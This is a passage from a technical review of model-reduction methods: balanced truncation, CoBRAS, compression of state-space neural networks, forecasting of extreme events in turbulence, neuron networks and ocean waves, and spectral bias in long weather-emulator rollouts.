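$P$ is the covariance the state would have if the inputs were independent noise of variance 1. Ranking directions by $P$ alone therefore amounts to POD.

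Next comes the observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each direction shows in later outputs:

$$Q = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (A^{\top})^i C^{\top} C A^i = \begin{pmatrix} 5.3 & 43.1 \\ 43.1 & 462.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the system starts in state $x$ and receives no input, the squared outputs add up to $x^{\top} Q x$. One unit of vortex thus produces 88 times as much squared output as one unit of streak. When the output is the whole state and the sum stops at a fixed horizon, the diagonal entries of $Q$ are the emergent contributions that Kuskova and colleagues computed.

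Both Gramians depend on units. Measuring the vortex in units ten times smaller would multiply its entry in $P$ by 100 and divide its entry in $Q$ by 100. The eigenvalues of the product $PQ$ stay the same, and their square roots are the Hankel singular values, here 59.0 and 9.8. These values therefore avoid the scale problem that affected several of the earlier scores, although they still depend on the units of the inputs and outputs.

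The third step is the balancing transform, a change of coordinates $x = Tz$ that makes both Gramians equal to the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel values on the diagonal. Each coordinate direction is then excited as strongly as it is observed, so the Hankel values rank the directions by both. The last step is to delete the directions with the smallest Hankel values.

An error bound comes with the method. If the reduced model keeps $r$ of $n$ directions and $\hat{y}$ is its output, then for every input sequence

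$$\|y - \hat{y}\| \le 2\,(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|w\|,$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the Hankel values in decreasing order and the norms are root sums of squares over all time steps. No model with $r$ states can have a worst-case error below $\sigma_{r+1}$ per unit of input. With one of two directions kept, the worst-case error in the example lies between 9.8 and 19.7, whereas the full system amplifies a steady input by a factor of 100.

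The table compares the streak after a unit push to the vortex with the forecasts of two models that have one mode each.

| Steps after the push | Full system | One POD mode | One balanced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 0.01 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 0.01 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1.9 |

The POD model reproduces none of the growth. The balanced model is wrong at the start, because its single mode can only decay, but afterwards its response is roughly the right size.

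The POD mode is proportional to $(1, 0.013)$ and the balanced mode to $(1, 0.034)$, so both are nearly pure streak. The models differ in how they calculate the mode's amplitude from the present state. POD projects the state orthogonally onto its mode, which gives about $s + 0.013v$. Balanced truncation uses a second set of patterns, the adjoint modes, which gives $0.77s + 6.7v$, so the amplitude includes the streak that a vortex will later produce.

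Ilak and Rowley found the same in the channel. The first three POD modes and the first three balanced modes spanned virtually identical sets of states, and they concluded that the adjoint modes were most likely responsible for the better forecasts. *State-dependent convergence of Galerkin-based reduced-order models for Couette flow* (Zong, Maia and colleagues, 2025) examined flow between two walls that slide in opposite directions. For disturbances that do not vary along the flow, the balanced modes were mostly streaks and their adjoint modes were mostly vortices.

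With 133,120 variables, each Gramian would have almost 18 billion entries, so Ilak and Rowley avoided computing the Gramians. They collected one set of snapshots of the response by running the simulation forwards, and a second set by running adjoint simulations, which carry sensitivities back from the outputs. A singular value decomposition of the products between the two sets gives the leading balanced modes. The output was the whole flow field, so they projected it onto the first five or ten POD modes to reduce the number of adjoint simulations.

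An alternative is to simplify each Gramian separately and then balance the results. This is less accurate because it can discard a direction that the inputs hardly excite, even if that direction strongly affects the output.

### Nonlinear systems: CoBRAS

The Gramians above require a fixed matrix $A$. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, replaced them with two averages that exist for nonlinear systems as well. They named the method CoBRAS, for covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots. Let $F$ be the function that maps the present state to the sequence of outputs over a chosen horizon. The two averages are

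$$W_x = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}], \qquad W_g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\top}],$$

taken over states that the system visits on typical trajectories. $W_x$ records how large the state usually is in each direction, and $W_g$ how sensitive the later outputs are to it. When the coordinates change, these matrices transform exactly as the Gramians do, so the balancing procedure carries over without modification.

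Otto and colleagues prove that if the states are Gaussian and independent of the inputs, the mean squared error in the outputs is at most $\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ now come from $W_x$ and $W_g$. They expect similar bounds to hold for many other distributions. The bound applies to the best possible function of the retained coordinates, so a forecasting model built on those coordinates can have a larger error.

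Using gradients reduces the number of samples needed. If the outputs depend on only $r$ directions out of $n$, then $r$ random gradient samples are generally enough to find them, whereas output values alone would require varying the state in all $n$ directions. Otto and colleagues differentiate a random combination of the outputs rather than each output separately, so each gradient sample takes one backward calculation. They applied the method to a system with three variables and to a simulated jet with about 100,000. They also point out that autoencoders and other nonlinear forms of principal component analysis share POD's tendency to discard coordinates with low variance, which is a weakness.

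### Turbulent flow

The advantage of balanced modes shrinks or disappears once a flow is turbulent. Zong and colleagues built models of Couette flow from POD modes, balanced modes and controllability modes, which are the eigenvectors of the controllability Gramian, ranked by their energy in a linear model driven by noise. They took the POD modes from a simulation of the turbulent flow and computed the others from equations linearised around either the smooth flow or the turbulent average.

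Balanced modes worked best near the smooth state. One mode across the channel for each horizontal wave pattern was enough to make the model stable, as the real flow is, and five reproduced the temporary growth. POD models needed up to 19 modes for stability alone. In the turbulent state, POD modes worked better. With five modes per wave pattern, the POD model reproduced most of the velocity statistics and the timing of the streaks, while the model with balanced modes from the smooth flow returned to smooth flow and the models with balanced modes from the turbulent average diverged. With 20 or more modes, all the models performed reasonably well in both states.

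One reason is that equations linearised around an average flow leave out the break-up of streaks, which depends on the streaks themselves. In turbulence, streaks become wavy and break up, creating new vortices that feed new streaks. The data used to compute the POD modes included this process.

Another reason is that balanced modes are not perpendicular to one another. In *Mean-flow-based reduced-order models of turbulent channel flow*, Addison-Smith, Maia and colleagues (2026) explain that the nonlinear term in the equations of motion only moves energy between patterns and creates none. Projection onto perpendicular modes preserves this property, but projection with separate adjoint modes may not. Their balanced models with few modes also blew up.

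Addison-Smith and colleagues also tested short forecasts. They picked 100 random moments from a simulation of turbulent channel flow, started each reduced model from the same flow field and averaged the errors. Controllability modes reproduced the initial field better than balanced modes did, but balanced modes predicted later states better, as the theory suggests. In models with 405 modes, the balanced ones had the lower error from about 30 viscous time units (a time scale set by friction at the wall) onwards. The gain was slight, did not hold for every starting moment and hardly carried over to long-run statistics. POD modes gave the best forecasts overall.

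These results don't show that energy is a better guide than influence in turbulence, because the POD modes came from the turbulent flow itself and the balanced modes came from a linear approximation to it. CoBRAS would make a fairer comparison because it takes both of its averages from the flow's actual trajectories, but neither study included it.

### Compressing state-space models

State-space models are neural networks for long sequences such as text, audio or the pixels of an image read one by one. Each layer contains a linear system of the kind above, which updates a hidden state at every step, and the nonlinear operations are between these systems. Running a layer takes more computation when it has more hidden states, so deleting states reduces the computation the model needs. If the matrices are fixed after training, the weights alone determine the Gramians and Hankel values, so computing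 them requires no data.

Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that ordinary training produces layers that compress badly. The Hankel values decline slowly, so no small set of states accounts for most of a layer's input-output behaviour. They added the sum of all Hankel values to the training loss, which pushes the network towards solutions with a few large values and many tiny ones. They proved that this sum is differentiable, even though individual Hankel values are not always, so gradient descent can reduce it. They also used matrices made of two-by-two rotation blocks, which reduces the number of operations needed to compute the Gramians from the cube of the number of states to the square.

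They trained networks with and without this penalty, then applied balanced truncation without retraining. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, classifying small greyscale photographs, judging whether film reviews were positive, and deciding whether a path connects two points in an image (PATH, with a larger version called PATH-X).

| Task | Chance accuracy | States removed | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
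|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10% | 80% | 11.1% | 98.9% |
| Photographs | 10% | 80% | 21.1% | 81.4% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 90% | 50.0% | 86.4% |
| PATH-X | 50% | 70% | 50.4% | 82.8% |
| PATH-X | 50% | 80% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| PATH | 50% | 80% | 50.4% | 50.5% |

On PATH, the penalty hardly changed the distribution of Hankel values, and the compressed network did no better than guessing. The method also cannot help a network already trained without the penalty, because changing coordinates does not change the Hankel values.

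In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) cut states early in training instead. On most tasks, their method, CompreSSM, tries to truncate the model four times during the first 10% of training. Each time, it keeps the smallest number of states whose Hankel values add up to a set share of the total. Training then continues with the smaller network, which can adapt to the removal of the states.

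On colour photographs, the full network had 384 states per layer and reached 86.5% accuracy. CompreSSM reduced it to about 93 states with an accuracy of 85.7%, and training ran 1.5 times as fast. A network that started with about 93 states reached only 81.8%. On handwritten digits, CompreSSM reduced the network from 256 states to about 13 and reached 95.9%, compared with 92.6% for a network trained at that size. CompreSSM brought no consistent gain on tasks where the number of states made little difference, such as Pathfinder and matching scientific articles.

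Cutting states early in training is safe only if the states that look unimportant then would have stayed unimportant. Chahine and colleagues proved that one training step changes each Hankel value by at most a computable amount, which let them track the values through training. They could not prove that low values stay low, but in their experiments low-ranked states seldom gained much importance. In a more cautious version, they save a copy of the model before each cut and go back to it if accuracy on held-out data falls.

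They also tested a penalty on the sum of Hankel values, with much less favourable results than those of Schwerdtner and colleagues. On digits, the penalised networks reached at most 95.9%, even before compression, and took about 17 times as long to train as the ordinary network. The two groups used different layer designs, so their figures are not directly comparable, and it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the penalty.

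Both groups worked with layers whose matrices stay the same at every step. Mamba, a widely used type of state-space model, computes its matrices from the current input, which lets it store some inputs and ignore others. It therefore has no single $A$, $B$ and $C$ from which to compute Gramians. Schwerdtner and colleagues leave this case to future work, while Chahine and colleagues propose averaging the dynamics over the inputs and balancing the average.

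### Strongly read, rarely written

For a state that doesn't interact with the others, the Hankel value is $\sqrt{P_{ii}Q_{ii}}$, the geometric mean of how strongly the inputs drive the state ($P_{ii}$) and how strongly the outputs depend on it ($Q_{ii}$). A large $Q_{ii}$ can make up for a small $P_{ii}$, which is how a balanced model preserves the vortex's influence. But if $P_{ii}$ is small enough, the state is among the first removed, even if the outputs depend on it strongly.

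Whether a rare state gets a small first factor depends on how the Gramian is computed. In a layer with fixed matrices, it is computed from the weights, as if every input channel constantly carried noise of the same strength. A channel that is almost always zero therefore counts as much as one that is often active, and the error bound covers rare input sequences as well as common ones. But the bound applies only to the output of one linear layer. Later nonlinear layers could turn a small error on an unusual input into a wrong answer, and if this happened once in ten thousand cases, the average accuracies in the table would barely change.

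When the first factor comes from data, as in CoBRAS, rarity lowers it directly. Suppose the system with the rare switch from the first section has two separate outputs, the ordinary noise $u$ and the switch term $10s$. The switch's entry in $W_x$ is its firing frequency, 0.0001, and its effect of 10 gives an entry of 100 in $W_g$. The product is 0.01, the same score as under zero ablation. The noise scores 1, so a model that keeps only one direction drops the switch. To outrank the noise, the switch would need an effect of more than 100.

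Averaging the matrices of a model like Mamba could penalise rare states even more. Suppose a state receives input on only one token in a thousand, with strength 1. The average strength is 0.001, so the state's Hankel value in the averaged system would be 1,000 times smaller than if every token wrote to it at that strength. With CoBRAS-style averages of squares, it would be about 32 times smaller, the square root of 1,000.

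Someone who knows which rare events matter can counteract this by giving them more weight among the samples or by choosing an output that responds mainly to them. Researchers face the same choice when they apply CoBRAS to extreme events or prune other kinds of network. Either approach requires examples of the rare event, or at least a quantity that indicates it, before the compression starts.

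## Predicting extreme events in turbulence, neuron networks and ocean waves

An extreme event happens when a quantity crosses a threshold it rarely reaches. The quantity might be the height of a wave, the energy a fluid dissipates or the combined activity of many neurons. Researchers often set the threshold two to four standard deviations above the mean. To forecast an event, they look for its precursors, the states after which it is likely to happen soon.

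Principal components tend to miss precursors for two reasons. Extreme events are rare, so the states that lead to them add little to the variance of a long record. These states also often differ from ordinary ones only by a weak disturbance that later grows, such as the vortices in channel flow. Zolman and colleagues instead rank patterns by how strongly they affect the future of the quantity of interest.

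### Coordinates from gradients

Zolman and colleagues start a simulation from a state $x$, run it for a set number of steps and record the quantity of interest $q$ at each step. They wrote their simulators in software that differentiates programs automatically, so they can backpropagate from these values to the starting state. They repeat this for thousands of states and pass the states and gradients to CoBRAS, the form of balanced truncation for nonlinear systems. CoBRAS returns a few coordinates, each a weighted sum of the state variables, and matching patterns for converting the coordinates back into states.

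To forecast events, they train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw a curved boundary between states that are followed by an event within a set time and states that aren't. They also test whether the coordinates cause the events by pushing the simulated system along the matching patterns and checking whether the events stop.

### Bursts in Kolmogorov flow

Kolmogorov flow is a two-dimensional flow in a square with periodic edges, driven by a force that varies as a sine wave across the square. At a Reynolds number of 40 it is chaotic, and its energy dissipation occasionally spikes. Zolman and colleagues simulated it with 65,536 variables, classed as extreme any dissipation more than two standard deviations above the mean, and computed gradients over 4 time units.

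The four most sensitive coordinates measure waves close to $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 4y$ and $\cos 4y$. Mohammad Farazmand and Themistoklis Sapsis linked these waves to bursts in 2017, when they searched for the starting state that most increases the energy entering the flow. In a plot of the first two coordinates, ordinary states form a ring and bursts move inside it. The distance from the centre is the strength of the wave in $x$, so this wave is weak during a burst. A plot of the first two principal components also shows a ring, but the bursts are scattered among the ordinary states.

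In this flow, principal component analysis kept the relevant pattern. Its first two patterns look identical to the first two that CoBRAS uses to rebuild the state. The methods differ in how they calculate a pattern's amplitude from the state, as Ilak and Rowley also found in channel flow. The principal-component amplitude presumably includes other motion that usually accompanies the wave, which would blur the distance from the centre.

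With two sensitive coordinates, the classifier detected most bursts up to about 8 time units in advance. At 16 time units or more, its detection rate levelled off at about 50%. Zolman and colleagues needed at least eight principal components to match this performance. The two coordinates also detected more bursts than a classifier that received all 65,536 variables, probably because it had too few examples to learn which variables mattered. The advantage over principal components narrowed at Reynolds numbers above 60, where bursts are more common. The test data were the last 1,000 time units of a single simulation, so these rates come from a limited number of separate bursts.

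The ranking depended on the gradient horizon. With a horizon of 1 time unit, the wave in $4y$ was the most important pattern, but with a horizon of 8 it did not clearly appear among the first six. Forecasts from the first four coordinates were nearly the same either way.

For the causal test, the controller computed the two coordinates once per time unit and pushed the flow towards a circle at the ring's median radius. In the example that Zolman and colleagues show, the uncontrolled flow had several bursts and the controlled flow had none. The squared size of the push never exceeded about 0.5% of that of the flow. This is good evidence that the wave influences bursts, because the definition of a burst involves only dissipation, not the coordinates. However, they show only one example and report no controller based on principal components for comparison. Since the leading patterns of the two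 methods look the same, such a controller would push the flow in almost the same way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the wave influences bursts than that either method is better at finding the wave.

### Synchronised neurons

The second system is a network of 101 model neurons, all connected to one another. Each follows the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, which model a cell's firing with a fast variable $x$ and a slow variable $y$. Usually only some of the neurons fire together, but occasionally all of them do, and the average energy per neuron rises to about 0.3. Zolman and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.07, four standard deviations above the mean, and computed gradients over 100 time units.

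The $y$ variables are about a tenth the size of the $x$ variables, so they have about a hundredth of the variance and contribute little to the principal components. The principal components also give more weight to low-numbered neurons, which are active more often. In contrast, the sensitive coordinates all have a sharp peak near neuron 23, in both variables. An earlier study of the same network by Ansmann and colleagues found that extreme events become much more likely once 23 neurons are active. The neurons activate roughly in numerical order, so neuron 23 matters because its activation brings the network to about that threshold.

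Its two variables, $x_{23}$ and $y_{23}$, must also have the same sign for the activity to grow towards full synchronisation. If their signs are opposite, the network returns to normal. In a network of 1,001 neurons, the peak was at neuron 226. Ansmann and colleagues had found no extreme events in that network with fewer than 223 neurons excited, and an event almost every time with more than 224. In a third network, with 10,000 neurons and mostly local connections, no single neuron stood out.

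The controller for these networks applied a push only while the classifier predicted an event within 50 time units. The push had a fixed size, about 1% of the average size of the state in the 101-neuron network. The controller prevented synchronisation in the example trajectories for all three networks.

### Rogue waves

The third system is a model of deep-ocean waves that travel in one direction. A rogue wave affects only a small stretch of water, so a pattern that covers the whole ocean describes it badly. Zolman and colleagues therefore developed a local version of CoBRAS. Its quantity of interest is the wave energy in a narrow window that moves at the average speed of the wave groups, followed for 200 time units. Because the equations are the same everywhere, they could shift each sampled window to a common origin, compute the patterns once, and then slide them along the ocean as a filter.

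The patterns were much wider than the window. Their width was close to the wave group length that earlier research had found most likely to produce a rogue wave. They also extended further to the left than to the right, and the left is the side from which faster waves catch up with the window. Principal components of short stretches of water lacked this asymmetry and resembled sine waves.

The wave classifier used eight coordinates to predict whether the wave height would be more than about four standard deviations above the mean. The table shows results on held-out data.

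| System | Ordinary states classified correctly | States before an event classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 101 neurons | 96% | 87% |
| 1,001 neurons | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| 10,000 neurons | 84.3% | 95.7% |
| Rogue waves | 97.7% | 92.7% |

These accuracies would still produce many false alarms if events were rare enough. If an event followed 1% of states, for example, the classifier for 101 neurons would correctly flag 0.87% of all states and wrongly flag 3.96%, so only 18% of its alarms would be right. For rogue waves, many false alarms were at places where a wave grew without becoming extreme. Zolman and colleagues give no results for classifiers trained on principal components in the networks or the waves, so the size of the advantage in those systems is unknown.

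In the example, the wave controller acted on at most 3% of the ocean at any time. The waves still grew somewhat at first, but none reached the threshold.

### Gradients from a learned model

CoBRAS requires a differentiable simulator, which researchers often lack. Zolman and colleagues tested a substitute on Kolmogorov flow. They trained a Fourier neural operator, a neural network designed for fields such as fluid flows, to predict the next snapshot from the current one, then backpropagated through its repeated predictions instead of through the simulator.

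The first two sensitive patterns were nearly identical to those from the true gradients, and the first four covered the same waves. The two sets began to differ after the fifth. The network had learned from images with a quarter of the resolution in each direction, and such networks tend to reproduce fine detail poorly. A mechanism that depends on fine detail could therefore be missing from its gradients. Low prediction error would not rule this out, because a model can predict the next state well on average and still have inaccurate derivatives in directions along which the state varies little.

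### Searching for unusual outputs

Farazmand, Sapsis and colleagues developed another approach, which treats extreme events as excursions from the set of states where the system spends most of its time. Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*, give each starting state a danger score, the largest value that the quantity of interest reaches within a horizon $\tau$:

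$$f(x) = \max_{0 \le t \le \tau} q(x(t)).$$

Each score requires a simulation, so they calculate it for a few states and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every other state. One way to choose the next state to simulate is to pick the one with the largest uncertainty. Blanchard and Sapsis multiply the uncertainty by a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_x(x)}{p_f(f(x))},$$

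where $p_x$ is the probability density of the starting state and $p_f$ that of the resulting output. A state gets a large weight if it is likely compared with the output it produces.

For example, suppose that a system has nine common starting states with probability 0.11 each and ten rare ones with probability 0.001 each. One of the rare states leads to an output of 10, and all the others lead to 0. An output of 0 then has probability 0.999 and an output of 10 has probability 0.001. Using probabilities in place of densities, the weights are:

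| Starting state | Probability of state | Probability of output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, harmless | 0.11 | 0.999 | 0.11 |
| Rare, harmless | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Rare, dangerous | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The dangerous state gets about nine times the weight of a common one and about 1,000 times the weight of an equally rare but harmless one. The weights of all the states that lead to the same output add up to 1, so each output value gets the same total weight however rare it is. This removes the firing-frequency factor that made the rare switch in the first section look unimportant.

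The true output density is unknown at the start, so Blanchard and Sapsis estimate it from the Gaussian process and update it after each simulation. If the early simulations show no sign of a dangerous region, the weight cannot direct the search there, and the search can find the region only through the uncertainty term.

They tested the weight on an oscillator pushed by a random force, where large outputs came from unlikely forces. A method that weighted states by their probability alone sampled only the common forces, and its model missed the extreme outputs. Output weighting captured them with the same number of simulations. *Bayesian Optimization with Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling* (Blanchard and Sapsis, 2020) reports that the weight helped find the minimum of five of six test functions. It made no difference for the sixth, which has hardly any unusually low values.

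### Precursors outside the subspace

A simulated fluid has too many variables for this kind of search, and most combinations of their values never occur in practice. Blanchard and Sapsis therefore recommend searching the subspace spanned by the leading principal components of the system's usual states, within a few standard deviations of the mean. An advantage is that the components can be calculated from data containing no extreme events. But the search cannot find a precursor that depends on a direction outside this subspace.

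One of their own test systems illustrates the problem. It has three variables, and its extreme events are bursts in $z$, which follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(0.1 + 0.2x)\,z.$$

If $x$ stays near −1, $z$ grows at a rate of 0.1 per time unit, or about 148-fold over the 50 time units of the forecast. But if $z$ is exactly zero, it stays zero, so a state in the plane of $x$ and $y$ never leads to a burst. The two principal components that Blanchard and Sapsis searched roughly span this plane. If they had spanned it exactly, the search would have found no bursts. It predicted a largest burst of about 0.98, close to the 0.95 in the simulation, so its starting states must have had nonzero $z$.

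Blanchard and Sapsis similarly criticize active subspaces, which keep the directions with the largest average gradients. They point out that sampling more states within a subspace cannot correct the error from the directions left out. This applies equally to principal components, and a subspace chosen by gradients is at least related to the output.

They have two other objections to gradients. The first is that estimating a gradient by changing each variable in turn takes many simulations, at least 102 to 300 for the oscillator with ten inputs. Backpropagation largely solves this problem where a differentiable simulator exists. The second is that few of the gradient samples come from the unlikely states that lead to extreme events. CoBRAS shares this weakness, although in the systems Zolman and colleagues studied, gradients from the states the system normally visits were apparently enough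 to find the important directions.

### Growth rates as inputs to a forecaster

Another option is to measure how unstable the system currently is, without looking for fixed patterns. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events*, use the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of the fastest-growing small disturbance over the last $T$ time units:

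$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\ln \sigma_{\max}(\Phi),$$

where $\Phi$ is the propagator over that period and $\sigma_{\max}$ its largest singular value. If the fastest-growing disturbance grew 20-fold over 4 time units, $\Lambda$ is 0.75.

Calculating the full propagator of a large system would take one simulation per variable. Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis instead follow a few directions that turn with the flow and quickly align with the directions of fastest growth. They estimate the necessary derivatives from recorded snapshots, so they do not need the equations of motion. A Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, then predicts future dissipation from the recent history of $\Lambda$ and its rate of change.

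They also divide each training error by the probability density of the true value, so an error on a value that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. This gives each range of dissipation the same influence on training, as with the sampling weight above. On Kolmogorov flow at a Reynolds number of 40, forecasts from the growth rate were useful substantially further ahead than forecasts from past values of the observable.

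$\Lambda$ measures growth in any direction, whether or not it affects dissipation. The Transformer has to learn from examples which periods of growth end in a burst, so the method still needs a record that contains bursts. However, the method's directions adapt to the current state, while CoBRAS uses the same coordinates for all states.

### Several pathways to one event

Zolman and colleagues describe the coordinates they found as the mechanism behind the events. Their controllers are evidence that these coordinates play a causal role, but the same kind of event can have more than one cause. Moser, Chen and Andreou (2026), in *Mechanisms and pathways of extreme events in partially observed stochastic dynamical systems*, study systems with hidden variables. They estimate these variables twice, once from the observations up to each moment and once from the whole record. In one model, differences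 between the two estimates marked when a hidden precursor emerged. In another, they identified three pathways to an extreme event: weaker damping, stronger forcing, and a mixture of both.

A simple equation shows why gradients could reveal one pathway and not another. Let $dx/dt = -dx + f$, where $d$ on the right is the damping and $f$ the force. Over a short time $h$, raising the force by 1 adds $h$ to $x$, while lowering the damping by 1 adds $hx$. Changing the damping therefore has a tenth of the effect of changing the force when $x = 0.1$, but five times the effect when $x = 5$. Short-horizon gradients taken mostly in quiet periods, when $x$ is small, would be larger for the force even if weak damping caused most of the extreme events.

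A less common pathway may also rank too low to be one of the two coordinates the model keeps. Testing a controller on a few trajectories would not reveal the omission unless one of them followed that pathway.

Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis cite recent work on Kolmogorov flow in which bursts of similar size differed markedly in how predictable they were, depending on how they developed. They also note that earlier studies linked bursts to an exchange of energy between waves but did not establish what triggers it. The wave in $x$ may therefore be an intermediate step in many bursts rather than their original cause. A controller could still prevent bursts by acting on this step, but an earlier warning would require finding the trigger.

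With all these methods, someone must also choose the quantity of interest in advance. Small changes in the choice may not matter much. When Zolman and colleagues varied the width of the window for rogue waves, the patterns were similar for widths from $\pi/4$ to $2\pi$ and changed noticeably only at $4\pi$. But coordinates chosen for their effect on energy dissipation may be useless for predicting a different kind of failure, and the calculation would not indicate that such a failure was possible.

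## Small details that decide long simulations in weather emulators and game world models

Weather emulators and world models are neural networks that predict a system's next state from its present one. The system is the atmosphere for a weather emulator and an agent's environment, such as a video game, for a world model. Developers usually train both on one-step error, the squared difference between the predicted and true next state, averaged over all grid points or pixels. They then run the network for hundreds or thousands of steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Because one-step error measures predictive contribution, training can neglect a detail that has little effect on this error, even if the long simulation depends on it.

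### Spectral bias in weather emulators

Any weather map can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, and the map's squared error is the sum of the waves' squared errors. Long waves hold nearly all the energy. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) partly uses a simplified two-layer atmosphere in which the power of the longest and shortest waves differs by a factor of about a million. Leaving out the shortest wave then adds about as much squared error as a 0.1% error in the amplitude of the longest.

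Neural networks tend to learn long waves first and short waves late or never, which researchers call spectral bias. For a network with one hidden layer, the part of the training gradient that comes from waves of wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves per unit of length) is roughly proportional to

$$A(k)\,e^{-\pi |k| / 2|w|},$$

where $A(k)$ is the size of the remaining error at that wavenumber and $w$ is a weight in the network. Once the network has learned the long waves, their $A(k)$ is close to zero. For short waves $A(k)$ is small from the start, because the waves themselves are small, and the exponential shrinks it further. The weights then practically stop changing while the short waves are still wrong. Extending the argument to deep networks requires further approximations.

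Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran several published weather emulators far beyond their usual range of about two weeks. FourCastNet, GraphCast and a version of Pangu with one-hour steps became unstable. Pangu with longer steps and the second version of FourCastNet kept producing realistic maps, but their averages over ten simulated years had errors, such as Pangu's strong average winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero. The short waves were wrong from the first step, but the usual accuracy scores were still high then because long waves dominate them.

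Their explanation is that waves of different lengths interact in a turbulent flow, so errors in the short waves spread to the long ones. The simulation blows up if the long waves become too strong, and if they become too weak, it stays stable but drifts away from a realistic climate.

They called spectral bias a universal cause of instability, but GraphCast was an exception. Its short-wave error stayed roughly constant during the rollout, yet it still became unstable, which they attributed to a mechanism that had not been explored. They also wrote that more data, longer training or a larger network could not remove the bias. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (2026), however, reports that wider networks can reproduce fine scales better.

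The same work gives a reason to doubt that fine-scale errors cause most of the large-scale drift. An emulator trained on time steps of 1 to 24 hours was slightly worse at fine scales than emulators trained on a single step length, but its regional averages drifted much less. In the 15-day forecasts of *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), every baseline model gained too much fine-scale power over time, while the planetary scales stayed close to the truth. Fifteen days may be too short for the errors to spread to those scales, though.

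Weather emulators can either lose fine detail or add false detail in long simulations. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) ran nine emulators for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. At wavelengths below 250 km, some forecasts blurred, some stayed realistically sharp, and others developed artificial detail.

### Training losses that count every scale

Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined three remedies: an extra penalty on errors in the short waves, a more accurate time-stepping scheme inside the network, and a correction to the spectrum during the rollout. They report stable simulations of hundreds of years with an accurate mean and variability.

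A simpler remedy changes only the training loss. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, sort the waves into $N$ bands by length and compare the predicted energy $\hat{E}_i$ in each band with the true energy $E_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\hat{E}_i+\epsilon}{E_i+\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

When $\epsilon$ is zero, a band with 10% too little energy adds 0.01 to the sum, whether that band holds most of the total energy or a millionth of it. With a larger $\epsilon$, the weakest bands add almost nothing. The full loss adds this term to the ordinary squared error.

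They tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic one-dimensional equation often used as a benchmark. The spectrum error in the table is relative to the true energy, so the bands with the least energy can dominate the error.

| Training loss | Forecast error over 100 steps | Relative error in the energy spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.211 | 2,283 |
| With spectral term, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | 0.131 | 1,081 |
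| With spectral term, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | 0.139 | 79 |
| With spectral term, $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ | 0.146 | 1.6 |
| With spectral term, $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.163 | 0.36 |

The spectral term improved both scores, but the setting with the best spectrum had the worst forecasts of the four. The forecast errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.17, so the forecast ranking is uncertain, but the differences in the spectrum are much too large to be noise.

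In two-dimensional turbulence, a network trained with the spectral term kept a realistic energy spectrum for 900 steps, while the same network trained on squared error became unstable. Its forecasts were not significantly better correlated with the true flow, because an energy spectrum measures how strong the waves are but not where their crests lie. A simulation can therefore have the right amount of fine detail in the wrong places, which may be enough for climate statistics but does not help to forecast a particular storm. The spectral term also weights all bands equally by default, which corrects for differences in their energy but does not account for how much each band influences the later flow.

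Evidence from full weather models is less direct. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, the emulator FCN3 stayed closest to the true spectrum. It was trained with a spectral term, but its architecture also works with waves on a sphere, so it is unclear which of the two helped. *StretchCast* (2026) credits training on multi-step rollouts with preserving part of the fine-scale energy in a combined global and regional model. The model's error at short wavelengths did not grow steadily between 36 and 240 hours, though short waves in the wind remained hard to reproduce.

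### Injected and amplified error

A small error at each step matters much more if the simulator magnifies it afterwards. Let $e_n$ be the rollout error after $n$ steps and $d_n$ the fresh mistake that the emulator would make in one step from the true state. While errors are small,

$$e_{n+1} \approx J_f\, e_n + d_n,$$

where $J_f$ is the emulator's Jacobian, its matrix of local derivatives. The second term is injected error, which one-step training reduces directly. The first is amplified error, and it depends on derivatives that one-step training does not check.

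In *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained an emulator of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with a one-step error of 0.4%. Within four steps, its error passed 50% of the normal variation, the level at which they consider forecast skill lost. If the one-step errors had only added up, the total would have been about 1.6%. Chaos in the equation explains little of the rest, since small disturbances grow on average by only about 7% in four steps. To reach 50% in four steps, the emulator would have to multiply its existing error by roughly 4.6 at each step.

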